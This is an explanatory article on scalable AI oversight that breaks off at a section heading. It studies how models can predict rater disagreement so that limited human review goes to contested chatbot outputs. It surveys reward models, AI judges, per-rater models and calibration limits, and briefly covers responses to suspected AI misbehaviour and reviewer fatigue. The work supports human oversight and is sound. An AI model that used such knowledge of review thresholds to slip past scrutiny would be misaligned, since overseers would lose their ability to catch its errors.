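# Using predicted rater disagreement to route contested cases in AI oversight

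## What does it mean to route cases by predicted disagreement?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too plentiful, or too hard, for people to check unaided. When Amodei and colleagues posed the problem in 2016, they asked how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were using the term for supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give both definitions and argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before AI output becomes too hard for experts to understand. Their main example is software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

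In routing by predicted disagreement, a model forecasts how a varied group of people would split if they all rated each output, and limited human attention goes to the outputs with a large forecast split. This mainly addresses the number of outputs to review, whereas research has mostly focused on the difficulty of judging them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as a search for ways that weaker systems can oversee stronger ones, for example by having capable systems debate each other. Bodkin and colleagues know of no frontier laboratory that has documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. The fullest worked example of routing by predicted disagreement comes from content moderation.

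### One item, from output to decision

Suppose a company has 10,000 chatbot answers a day to rate. One of them went to a user who asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and it lists some. Raters must say whether the answer is harmful. (The prompt is a real one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found raters at odds over two answers to it, one listing methods and the other rejecting physical discipline altogether.)

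The first rating may come from a person, but at this volume it will usually come from a model. According to Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), careful human review of every action would cost too much during training, and even more in deployment. Developers use two main kinds of model to produce this rating.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person chose one and rejected the other. It gives each answer a single score, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version, in which an S-shaped function converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well.

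An AI judge needs no such training because it is a language model with a written rubric in its prompt. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes such judges as cheap, scalable proxies for people. Researchers now also propose using AI judges for scientific peer review, student grading and hiring.

Suppose the judge rates the pet answer "not harmful". A model then estimates that 60% of the rater pool would agree and 40% would call the answer harmful. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, built such a system for volunteer moderators on Reddit. Their model uses a comment and a moderator's identity to predict that moderator's vote. Repeating this for every moderator produces a predicted split. Other models don't predict individual votes. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in their survey *Beyond Consensus*, describe some that output a single disagreement score and others that output the whole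 distribution of labels.

The router uses the forecast to decide which items to flag for further review. It can apply a fixed cut-off, as Venire does when it recommends a panel wherever the model predicts that no side will reach 70% of the moderators. The pet answer would qualify. Or it can rank the day's items by predicted disagreement and flag as many as the review budget allows. If the budget covers 1,000 of 10,000 items, the router flags the 1,000 with the highest predicted disagreement and keeps the first rating for the other 9,000.

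When a comment is flagged in Venire, it stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, each without seeing the earlier votes. A flag could also start a debate between AI systems or send the item to a specialist or a policy team. Google DeepMind's plan lists more severe responses for deployed systems: auditing the incident, replacing the suspicious action with a safer one, and in extreme cases shutting the system down. Those responses suit cases where the AI is suspected of misbehaving. A prediction that people would disagree about pet discipline is not evidence of misbehavior, so the natural response is to collect more opinions.

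Flagging every case for review would be expensive, and it may also be less safe than flagging only some. In the simulations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), each escalation uses up some of a reviewer's attention and makes rubber-stamping more likely, so safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. The study modeled tired reviewers and did not test human ones, but the mechanism is plausible.

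### Measuring a split

For a yes-or-no rating, let p be the share of raters who say yes. If two raters are drawn at random from a large pool, the chance that the first says yes and the second says no is p(1−p). The reverse order is equally likely, so the two disagree with probability 2p(1−p). This probability is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when raters are evenly split. The variance of the ratings is p(1−p), half the probability of disagreement, so a router that ranks yes-or-no items will order them the same way with either measure.

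Ratings with more than two options need a more general formula. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) wanted to predict which patients needed a second doctor. They worked with doctors who graded photographs of the retina from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. Their measure of disagreement is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of doctors who chose each grade. A grade's squared share is the chance that two random draws both land on that grade, so the sum is the chance that the draws agree, and the measure is the chance that they disagree. A 3-2 split among five raters gives 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. A 5-0 split gives 1 − 1² = 0.

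On a graded scale, the variance is no longer just a rescaling of the chance that two raters disagree, because it also depends on how far apart their grades are. If half the doctors choose grade 1 and half choose grade 2, two randomly chosen doctors disagree half the time. The same is true if half choose grade 1 and half choose grade 5, but the variance is 4 instead of 0.25. The variance is probably the better guide when a patient's referral depends on the grade.

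The chance that two raters differ also determines how many extra ratings a flagged item needs on average. In simulations, Koshy and colleagues gave each flagged comment a second rater, and a third only if the first two disagreed. A 60-40 item would then need 1.48 extra ratings on average, so a thousand such items would need 1,480. Getting second opinions on all 10,000 items would take at least 10,000 extra ratings.

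### Scoring a forecast

Grading a router requires deciding which items count as contested. Koshy and colleagues counted a comment as contested if its five raters split 3-2, which covered 30% of the comments in a large collection rated for toxicity. A different cutoff would change every score below.

Suppose a router predicts disagreement on five items with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the items at 0.45 and 0.30 turn out to be contested. If the router flags the top two, one of its two flags is correct, so precision is one half. It also catches one of the two contested items, so recall is one half. If it flags the third item too, precision rises to two thirds and recall to 1.

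AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one contested and one uncontested item, in which the contested item has the higher forecast, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Here there are six pairs, and the contested item has the higher forecast in five of them. In the sixth, the contested item has a forecast of 0.30 and the uncontested one 0.40. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

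On the toxicity comments, the Venire model had an AUROC of 0.69, a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.43 when it did not know who would rate them. If those figures held for the 10,000 chatbot answers and 3,000 of them were contested, the router would flag about 2,300 answers, of which roughly 1,300 would be contested. The other 1,700 or so contested answers would go out as if settled. Accuracy alone obscures these misses, because the model classified 70% of comments correctly and a router that flagged nothing would score about the same.

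### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Observed disagreement is the split among the people who have rated an item. When only a few people have rated it, they may all agree even though the wider pool of raters would be divided. If the whole pool would split 60-40, for example, a panel of five would still be unanimous about 9% of the time.

Predicted disagreement is a forecast made before those ratings exist. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that a forecast can be right about the size of a split and wrong about its direction. If 20% of people say yes and the model forecasts 80%, the predicted variance of 0.16 is correct but the predicted majority is wrong. They also found that the prompting method that was better at predicting the size of the split was worse at predicting the majority.

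Disagreement among AI models is cheaper to collect than disagreement among human raters, but it is an imperfect substitute. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave one language model five moderator roles, such as protecting people from harm or defending free expression, and had it vote in each role on 1,000 social media comments from a hate speech dataset. They used the spread of the votes to identify the quarter of comments that human raters disagreed about most. The AUROC was 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wawer and Chudziak do not treat model disagreement and human disagreement as the same.

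*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows more directly that disagreement among AI judges can shrink while disagreement among people stays the same. In its experiment, five AI judges from three companies scored news summaries, and an editing model rewrote the parts of the rubric on which the judges differed most. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their agreement with expert raters did not detectably change. The experts' ratings were already on file, so the edit could not affect how much the experts disagreed with one another. (On two other datasets, of medical conversations and casual dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.) A router that counted the judges' votes would probably have flagged fewer summaries after the edit, even though people's opinions of the summaries had not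 changed.

Confidence is how sure a model is of its own answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured it by running a fact-checking model 50 times on the same sentence and taking the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. This share does not measure how many people would agree.

The pet answer shows why this matters. A judge asked to predict the majority label may choose "not harmful" with 100% confidence, and it would be right, since 60% of the pool chose that label. Ni and colleagues use a 60-40 item of this kind to show that the judge's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it is correct, is zero. But the 100% is confidence about the majority label, and anyone who reads it as a forecast of agreement will be badly wrong, because two random raters would differ on this item 48% of the time. The opposite mistake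 is also possible, since a model may be unsure of a date that every rater with a reference book would settle the same way.

### Two aims for a router

A company might use a router to bring each final label closer to the one most raters would give, or to find out which items divide people, whatever their final label. Koshy and colleagues treated these as distinct goals and measured them separately. In their simulations on the toxicity comments, sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement to panels uncovered more dissent than sending random ones, but it did not seem to bring final decisions any closer to the five-rater majority.

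Adding raters to a closely split item does little to identify the majority view, because each new rater is nearly as likely to side with the minority as with the majority. When raters split 60-40, one random rater sides with the majority 60% of the time, and a vote of three random raters does so 65% of the time.

If 90% of raters would call an item harmful but the first rater happened to pass it, its predicted disagreement is low, at 0.18, but a second look will very likely lead to a correction. Koshy and colleagues did best at matching the majority's judgment when they flagged such cases, where the first rating differed from the predicted majority.

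When a question has a correct answer, the equivalent aim is accuracy, and routing can serve that aim without predicting how anyone would vote. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which their fact-checking model was least confident. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%.

The other aim makes most sense when the majority label is in doubt. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, proposed sending possible hate speech to human moderators when a model predicts that members of the targeted group would disagree with the majority of raters. A router built to reproduce the majority's label would not send such posts for review. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) has a more statistical purpose. It suggests assigning more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer where consensus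 is strong.

If the aim is to find the majority's label, the pet answer ends up as "not harmful", the same label the judge gave it at the start. A company that wants to find disagreement learns that two in five raters object to the answer, and someone there has to decide what the chatbot should say next time.

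## How can a model learn from past ratings which cases will split raters?

The 60-40 forecast for the pet answer would come from a model trained on items people have already rated. Developers can build such a model in three main ways.

In direct prediction, the developer takes past items with several ratings each and calculates a disagreement score for every item, such as the chance that two raters differ. The developer then trains a model to predict that score from the item alone.

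In the classifier route, the developer trains a classifier to predict what share of raters will choose each label, then puts the predicted shares into the disagreement formula.

A per-rater model, like the one in Venire, predicts how each person in the rater pool would answer, and the developer counts the predicted votes.

These designs need different records. Direct prediction can't use an item with a single rating, because one rating contains no disagreement to measure. A classifier can use it, but single ratings don't show whether raters would split on an answer. Suppose 1,000 similar answers have one rating each, and 400 of those ratings are "harmful". The classifier learns a share of 40% whether raters would split 60-40 on every answer or all agree on which 400 are harmful. A per-rater model can use single ratings to predict disagreement if the records show who gave each one. If one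 person called nearly every answer about punishment harmful and another passed nearly all of them, the model can predict that they will differ on the next one, even if they have never rated the same item.

Small numbers of ratings also distort the scores used for direct prediction. Two raters will differ on a 60-40 item 48% of the time. The score is 0.5 when they differ and 0 when they agree, so it averages 0.24, half the true value of 0.48. With n raters, the average is (n−1)/n of the true value, so multiplying each score by n/(n−1) corrects it. Without that correction, items with ten ratings will look more contested, on average, than equally contested items with two.

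### Why a classifier can overestimate disagreement

Raghu and colleagues proved that the classifier approach is biased when raters have information the model lacks. In their medical example, the model received only a photograph of the eye, while doctors could also use the patient's history.

Write o for everything the raters see and x for the part the model receives. Let p(o) be the share of raters who would say yes, and let U(p) = 2p(1−p) be the chance that two of them differ. Many different cases can look identical to the model, so the best it can do is forecast their average disagreement:

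E[U(p(o)) | x]

Direct prediction aims at exactly this quantity, so its forecasts are right on average. A classifier does the averaging too early. It learns the average share of yes answers, and the developer applies U afterwards:

U(E[p(o) | x])

U is concave in p and peaks at p = 0.5, so by Jensen's inequality the score of an average is at least as high as the average of the scores. The classifier route therefore overestimates disagreement whenever the hidden information would have changed the split. For yes-or-no ratings, the excess is 2 × Var(p(o) | x), twice the variance of the true share among cases that look the same.

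Suppose a model receives only a chatbot's answer, "Yes, two tablets is fine", while raters also read the question. Half of the users asked about an adult and half about a toddler. Every rater calls the answer harmful in the toddler case and none does in the adult case, so true disagreement is zero in both. The classifier predicts a 50% chance that a rater will call the answer harmful, which gives a disagreement score of 0.5, the highest possible. A model trained directly on disagreement scores would predict zero, because every score in its training data would be zero. The true share of raters who call the answer harmful is 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, so its variance is 0.25. The classifier's bias is twice that variance, or 0.5, which is its entire score.

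The 50-50 output is still useful for finding answers that need a human check. An AI judge that also couldn't see the question would misjudge about half of them, and one human rater could correct it. But a router meant to find contested cases would send these answers to a panel, which would be unanimous every time.

The theorem doesn't cover per-rater models, but the same reasoning applies to them. A per-rater model that isn't given the question would assign each person a 50% chance of saying "harmful", and averaging those probabilities produces the same false split.

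This bias matters less for routing if it is the same for every item, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Raghu and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the bias does affect the ranking. Each item is a number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, centered on −1 and 1, and the label is the curve it came from. Labels are uncertain near zero and clear far from it. The model receives only the number's distance from zero. Both curves are equally likely at any given distance, so the classifier assigns 50-50 odds to every item and can't rank them, while direct prediction can recover the true disagreement exactly. When the team trained networks on more complicated versions, direct prediction reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.56 to 0.69 for prediction through a classifier.

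Hidden information can't fully explain the advantage of direct prediction. In another test, the team blurred photographs of house numbers and simulated labels with more errors for blurrier images. The model received the same blurred image that determined the labels, so the theorem did not apply. Direct prediction still scored higher, 0.88 to 0.76.

### The test on eye disease

The main experiment used the graded retinal photographs. Each typically had one to three grades, and doctors disagreed on more than 20% of them about whether the patient needed a specialist. Raghu and colleagues held back 20% of the patients for testing. Their first attempts to predict the raw disagreement score did poorly, so they converted it to high or low with a cut-off of 0.3. For a photograph with up to five grades, any disagreement puts the score above that cut-off.

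A plain classifier identified high-disagreement photographs with an AUROC of 0.734, while a model trained to predict disagreement directly reached 0.781. Retraining the classifier on photographs with several grades and recalibrating its probabilities raised its score to 0.766, which closed about two thirds of the gap. When the target was variance, these changes made no difference. Both classifiers scored 0.706, and the best direct model scored 0.748.

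The best direct models were small networks that took the classifier's internal features as input, because too few photographs had several grades to train a large network on disagreement alone. A developer who has many cases with one rating but few with several could do the same.

A second test checked whether the forecasts could predict likely mistakes as well as disagreement. It used a smaller set of photographs, each typically with more than ten individual grades, mostly from specialists. Each also had an adjudicated grade, which three doctors agreed on after discussing the case. The direct models had AUROCs of 0.798 to 0.810 for identifying photographs where the majority of individual grades differed from the adjudicated one, compared with 0.779 to 0.790 for the classifiers.

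The team then ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades lay from the adjudicated grade. The direct models' ranking was about as accurate as one based on the grades of five doctors, and the classifiers' about as accurate as one based on four. This is the study's most useful result for saving reviewers' time, because the model's ranking required no new grades. The result may not carry over to questions of value. Doctors can settle most diagnoses by discussion, but there is no adjudicated grade for whether advice on disciplining a pet is harmful.

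Direct prediction has shown less of an advantage in later work on text. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* compared it with models that predict the whole distribution of ratings. When trained with an objective that penalized probability placed far from the correct grade, the distribution models estimated variance about as well as the direct model. The theorem suggests this may be because little information is hidden when raters and the model read the same text, so the bias should be small. Unlike a single score, a full distribution can also show whether raters have gathered at opposite ends of the scale. However, items with opposed raters were harder to predict, and models often underestimated the opposition.

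### Predicting each rater's answer

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested several ways of predicting each rater's labels, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labeled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. Separate models for each rater took 158 minutes to train and predicted the majority label less well than an ordinary classifier, with an F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 53.5 out of 100, against 57.3. Some raters had labeled too few posts to train a model of their own. A better design used one language model for all raters and added a small output layer for each. It took 22 minutes to train and had an F1 of 59.5.

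Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then used the variance of the 18 predicted votes to forecast disagreement. This variance matched observed disagreement more closely than an ordinary classifier's probabilities did. However, when they trained a model to predict disagreement directly, its correlation with observed disagreement was 0.47, about the same as for the per-rater models, so modeling individual raters would not have helped a router that needs only a disagreement score.

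The forecasts could also be badly wrong on particular posts. Every rater who saw "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 44% of the predicted votes were for hate speech. A router would have treated this unanimous case as one of the most contested in the set.

Per-rater models do add information about who disagrees. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a much larger model for this purpose in *Jury Learning*. Their data held 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Everyone in the pool had rated at least 20 comments.

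The design comes from recommender systems, which predict how a particular viewer will rate a film. The model represents the comment, the rater and the rater's demographic groups as lists of numbers, and learns how combinations of these relate to ratings. The group data helps when a person has given few ratings, and the individual data captures how that person differs from the group. Film recommenders can usually rely on other viewers' ratings of the same film, but here the comments are new, so the model has to predict ratings from their text.

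A model that made the same prediction for everyone missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding raters' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from knowing the individual rater. Among the racial groups compared, the first model's error was largest for Black raters, and it fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

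A developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. To reach a decision, the system repeatedly draws 12 matching raters, averages their predicted ratings each time, and reports the median of those averages. When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose their own juries, the juries were more diverse than the original pool and changed 14% of the classifications. Choosing the raters is therefore a substantial decision. This also applies to a router, because an item can divide one pool of raters but not another.

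When a model predicts a group's average rating, its errors about individual raters partly cancel out. On 550 comments with ten raters each, the predicted average was off by only 0.27. Routing depends on the spread of ratings, where errors don't cancel in the same way. This model was trained to minimize squared error, so it predicts the rating a person would give on average to comments of that kind. Those predictions will tend to lie closer together than real ratings do, so their raw spread is likely to be too small.

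*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found a related weakness. The models made larger errors for raters who disagreed more with the others. For ratings on a 100-point range, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added more than 200 to the mean squared error. The researchers had expected a shortage of training data on a rater to be the main problem. Larger errors on dissenters are a problem for routing because dissenters are the raters who turn a consensus into a split.

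A shortage of data does limit some designs. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also used a dataset in which 82 people labeled emotions in Reddit posts, and some raters had no positive example of an emotion for the model to learn from. Xu and Jurgens note that a separate output layer per person scales poorly, whereas learned numerical descriptions of raters, like those in jury learning, can handle thousands of people with few ratings each. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree, so that each group can share one model. This predicted labels better than majority-vote training or individual models. It would presumably work worst for a rater who agrees with nobody.

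### Results from a 2025 competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on learning from disagreement in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the label a particular rater gave, and the other was to predict the share of raters choosing each label. The three best teams all predicted individual raters' labels first and used those predictions to estimate the shares.

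*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks. It puts a rater's past ratings into a language model's prompt, about 16 for irony and 35 for paraphrases, followed by the new item. The model then gives a probability for each possible answer. The team had already trained the model on more than 40 datasets, many with varied human answers, and then on the competition's own data. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which used a similar method with ten past ratings per person.

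For the irony data, Sorensen and Choi predicted the split by averaging the raters' predicted probabilities instead of rounding each one to a yes or no and counting the votes. If a model gives each of ten people a 60% chance of saying yes, rounding would produce ten yes votes and the forecast would wrongly be consensus, while averaging gives a 60-40 split.

Past ratings helped the winning system more than demographic details did. Its error on individual irony labels was 28.9%, which rose to 30.5% with only one past rating in the prompt and to 29.5% without demographic details. On sarcasm, removing the demographic details made no difference.

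These gains are small compared with a simple baseline. Always guessing the most common irony label gives an error of 31.6%, and only the winning team did significantly better. The predicted share of raters who found a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every reply the same split. Larger models might do better. Sorensen and Choi used a 12-billion-parameter model, and in their tests without extra training, a 27-billion-parameter version made fewer errors on irony.

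One team used no information about raters and still tied with the winner at predicting the irony split. It trained several models directly on the observed share of each label and averaged their outputs. As with the Gab posts, modeling individual raters worked well but wasn't necessary for predicting the split.

The competition did not test two problems that a company would face. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, whereas a real rater pool gains new members. The scoring measured how close a forecast came to the observed split or label, but a router mainly has to rank contested items above the others. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) compared five per-rater models and found that their order changed with the metric, so the choice of metric can decide which model comes out best.

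### From a forecast to a decision

A router needs to allow for errors this large. Conformal prediction calculates how much to allow, using past items that the model did not train on. The developer compares the forecast for each of these items with its observed disagreement and finds a margin that covers about 90% of the errors. Suppose disagreement runs from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.32. A new item with a forecast of 0.30 then gets an interval from 0 to 0.62. If new items come from the same mix as the past ones, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the true value on average. The same method works for labels, but it produces a set of plausible labels instead of an interval. If the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", neither can be ruled out at the chosen level of confidence.

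In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) used predicted disagreement to decide which comments a human should review. They used about 388,000 online comments with at least ten raters each, and trained a single network to predict both the toxicity label and the disagreement. If a is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, its disagreement score is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|. A unanimous comment scores 0, a 60-40 split scores 0.8, and an even split scores 1. A comment goes to a moderator if both labels remain plausible, or if the upper end of its predicted disagreement interval reaches a threshold the moderator chooses. With a threshold of 0.6, a comment with a predicted score of 0.30 would still go to review if its interval extended to 0.62.

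In the simplest version, every comment gets the same margin, so the rule is just a cut-off on the forecast: flagging a comment when its forecast plus 0.32 reaches 0.6 is the same as flagging it when the forecast reaches 0.28. The conformal step sets the cut-off but can't improve the ranking, though versions with a different margin for each comment can change the order. The 90% guarantee also applies to comments as a whole, not to contested ones separately. If a tenth of comments were heavily contested, the intervals could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

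The intervals were very wide. The simplest version produced intervals averaging about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the others were wider. The narrowest averaged 0.52 but contained the true value only 79% of the time.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues found that the model had mislabeled about 41% of the comments flagged because both labels remained plausible. They combined this figure with the share of ambiguous comments that the disagreement interval caught to get a single score. In a typical comparison, the score was 0.553 for the joint network and 0.551 for two separate networks, so joint training made little difference. The score is also hard to interpret because finding the model's mistakes and finding contested comments are different tasks.

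The false alarms are easier to interpret. For most versions of the joint network, the researchers set the threshold to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, and at that setting the rule also flagged 56% to 65% of the unambiguous ones. If the 85% and 56% rates held for the company with 10,000 chatbot answers a day, 3,000 of them contested, the router would flag 2,550 contested answers and about 3,900 uncontested ones. The total would be more than six times the review budget of 1,000.

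## Do reward models and AI judges notice when people are split?

Standard reward models and AI judges mostly don't show which cases divide people. If they did, a router would not need a separate disagreement model. Zhang and colleagues tested both on two collections of chatbot answers, so their study is more direct evidence for AI oversight than work on social media posts or medical photographs.

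### How often people disagree about chatbot answers

The first collection, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, four raters chose the better answer or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In the second, HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant.

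A pair counted as divided if raters preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was significant. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Developers may never see these cases. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, and the team had to restore them for this study. A reward model trained on the filtered version would have learned only from the easier items.

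To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each collection and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each collection to check that they could apply the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so the frequencies below are approximate. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

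| Cause | What divides raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some raters miss or excuse | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to turn a request down | 20% | 0% |
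| Safety | Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both collections. A company might reasonably decide not to spend its review budget on disagreements about length, but a forecast that gives only the size of a split can't distinguish them from disagreements about safety. Disagreements caused by errors are the only ones that a careful check could often settle.

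The pet question from MultiPref is a safety dispute. The HelpSteer2 sample contained no such disputes, so a disagreement model trained only on HelpSteer2 would have had few or no examples to learn from.

### Why one score per answer isn't enough

The only hint of disagreement that a standard reward model can give about a pair is a small gap between the two answers' scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps between a reward model's scores for two responses could identify the pairs that divided raters. They trained reward models on Llama 3 8B, some with the majority label for each pair and some with every individual rating, and also tested two larger published models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. On 500 held-out pairs from each collection, AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

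Training on all of MultiPref's ratings made little difference, giving an AUROC of 0.44, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on majority labels. In principle, using every rating should help, because a pair with a 50-50 split pushes the two scores together.

A small gap is also ambiguous because it may mean that half the raters strongly prefer each answer or that everyone finds the two equally good. One of the HelpSteer2 models, trained to predict the 1-to-5 scores, had an average gap of 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. A router that selects pairs with small gaps would therefore tend to pick ties rather than disagreements.

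This may explain why the scores fell below 0.5. The 70-billion-parameter model scored lowest, at 0.40, which means its gaps tended to be larger on divided pairs. Reversing its ranking would have produced an AUROC of 0.60, but a developer would need human ratings to know to reverse it.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts the mean and standard deviation of the scores people would give each answer. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The model represents the scores as a bell curve.

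Suppose the model scores the two answers to the pet question, giving the one that rejects physical discipline a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the one that lists methods a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.6. If the scores vary independently, the difference between them has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.

The model converts this difference into ratings. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Here it forecasts that 48% of raters will prefer the answer rejecting physical discipline, 33% will prefer the list of methods, and 19% will call a tie. During training, the developer adjusts the means and standard deviations until forecasts like these match the ratings people gave. (Training also allows for the fact that raters judge similar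 answers similarly, by letting the two scores move together when many raters call a tie.)

The score for divisiveness is

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where μ is an answer's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and λ sets how much the spread counts. The developer tunes λ on separate data. Lower scores mean more expected division. With λ at 0.5, the pet answers score 0.4 − 0.5 × 2.8 = −1.0.

Suppose two recipes have the same means, 3.4 and 3.0, but standard deviations of only 0.3 and 0.4. The model predicts that 54% of raters will call a tie, 42% will prefer the first recipe and 4% the second. The divisiveness score is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.05, so the router would send the pet answers for review first. A standard reward model with the same means would give both pairs a gap of 0.4, so its scores would not distinguish them.

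On MultiPref, this design raised the AUROC to 0.615, and it picked the answer people preferred about 66% of the time, as often as a standard reward model did. On HelpSteer2, its AUROC was 0.582. The best AUROC there, 0.648, came from a different design that predicts what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s, so an answer rates as divisive if both extremes are likely. It was slightly worse at picking the preferred answer, at 66% compared with 68%.

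These are real improvements, but even an AUROC of 0.648 would make for a weak router.

Zhang and colleagues also used the second design to find contested prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests for testing chatbots. They averaged the predicted divisiveness of five leading models' answers to each prompt and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. For 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused. Another eight were underspecified. These are the kinds of cases a company would want to find. However, it is hard to tell how much the ranking helped, because there are no such labels for 50 random prompts to compare against.

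### Problems with learning a spread

Estimating a spread is harder when raters have only said which answer they prefer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that such choices can't determine the means and standard deviations. For two bell curves, the chance that a rater prefers A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the ratio into a probability. In the pet example the ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2, which gives 58%. Doubling every mean and standard deviation gives 0.8/4, which is also 0.2.

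Doubling everything would not change a router's ranking, because every divisiveness score would double too. It also isn't possible in Zhang and colleagues' design, where fixed cut-offs for ties and slight preferences set the scale. A more serious, practical problem is that when Fang and colleagues trained models on preferences alone, the predicted spread was strongly correlated with the predicted mean, so it carried little separate information about disagreement.

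To fix this, they add two coarse labels to each answer, showing whether its quality clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second. Only a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 fits both numbers. With these labels, the correlation between mean and spread weakened, and models trained on MultiPref picked the better answer in 78% to 82% of cases on a standard test, up from 73%.

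That test measures whether a model picks the right answer, which is a different skill from finding contested pairs. The coarse labels also came from another reward model or from AI judges, so a spread learned from them may partly reflect how hard those systems' scores are to predict. A company that wants to forecast human disagreement would therefore do better to collect the labels from several people.

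A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't show raters split into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model without this restriction. The model refines random noise step by step into a plausible score, and repeating this many times produces a distribution of scores. In HelpSteer2, 24% of answers received both low and high helpfulness scores, so such splits are common.

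The model's distribution had separate clusters for 63% of the answers with both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings were within one point of each other. A router that flagged every answer with separate clusters would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.63 for distinguishing these two groups, so the more flexible model does not seem to find contested answers much better than the simpler ones do.

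### AI judges name winners on divided pairs

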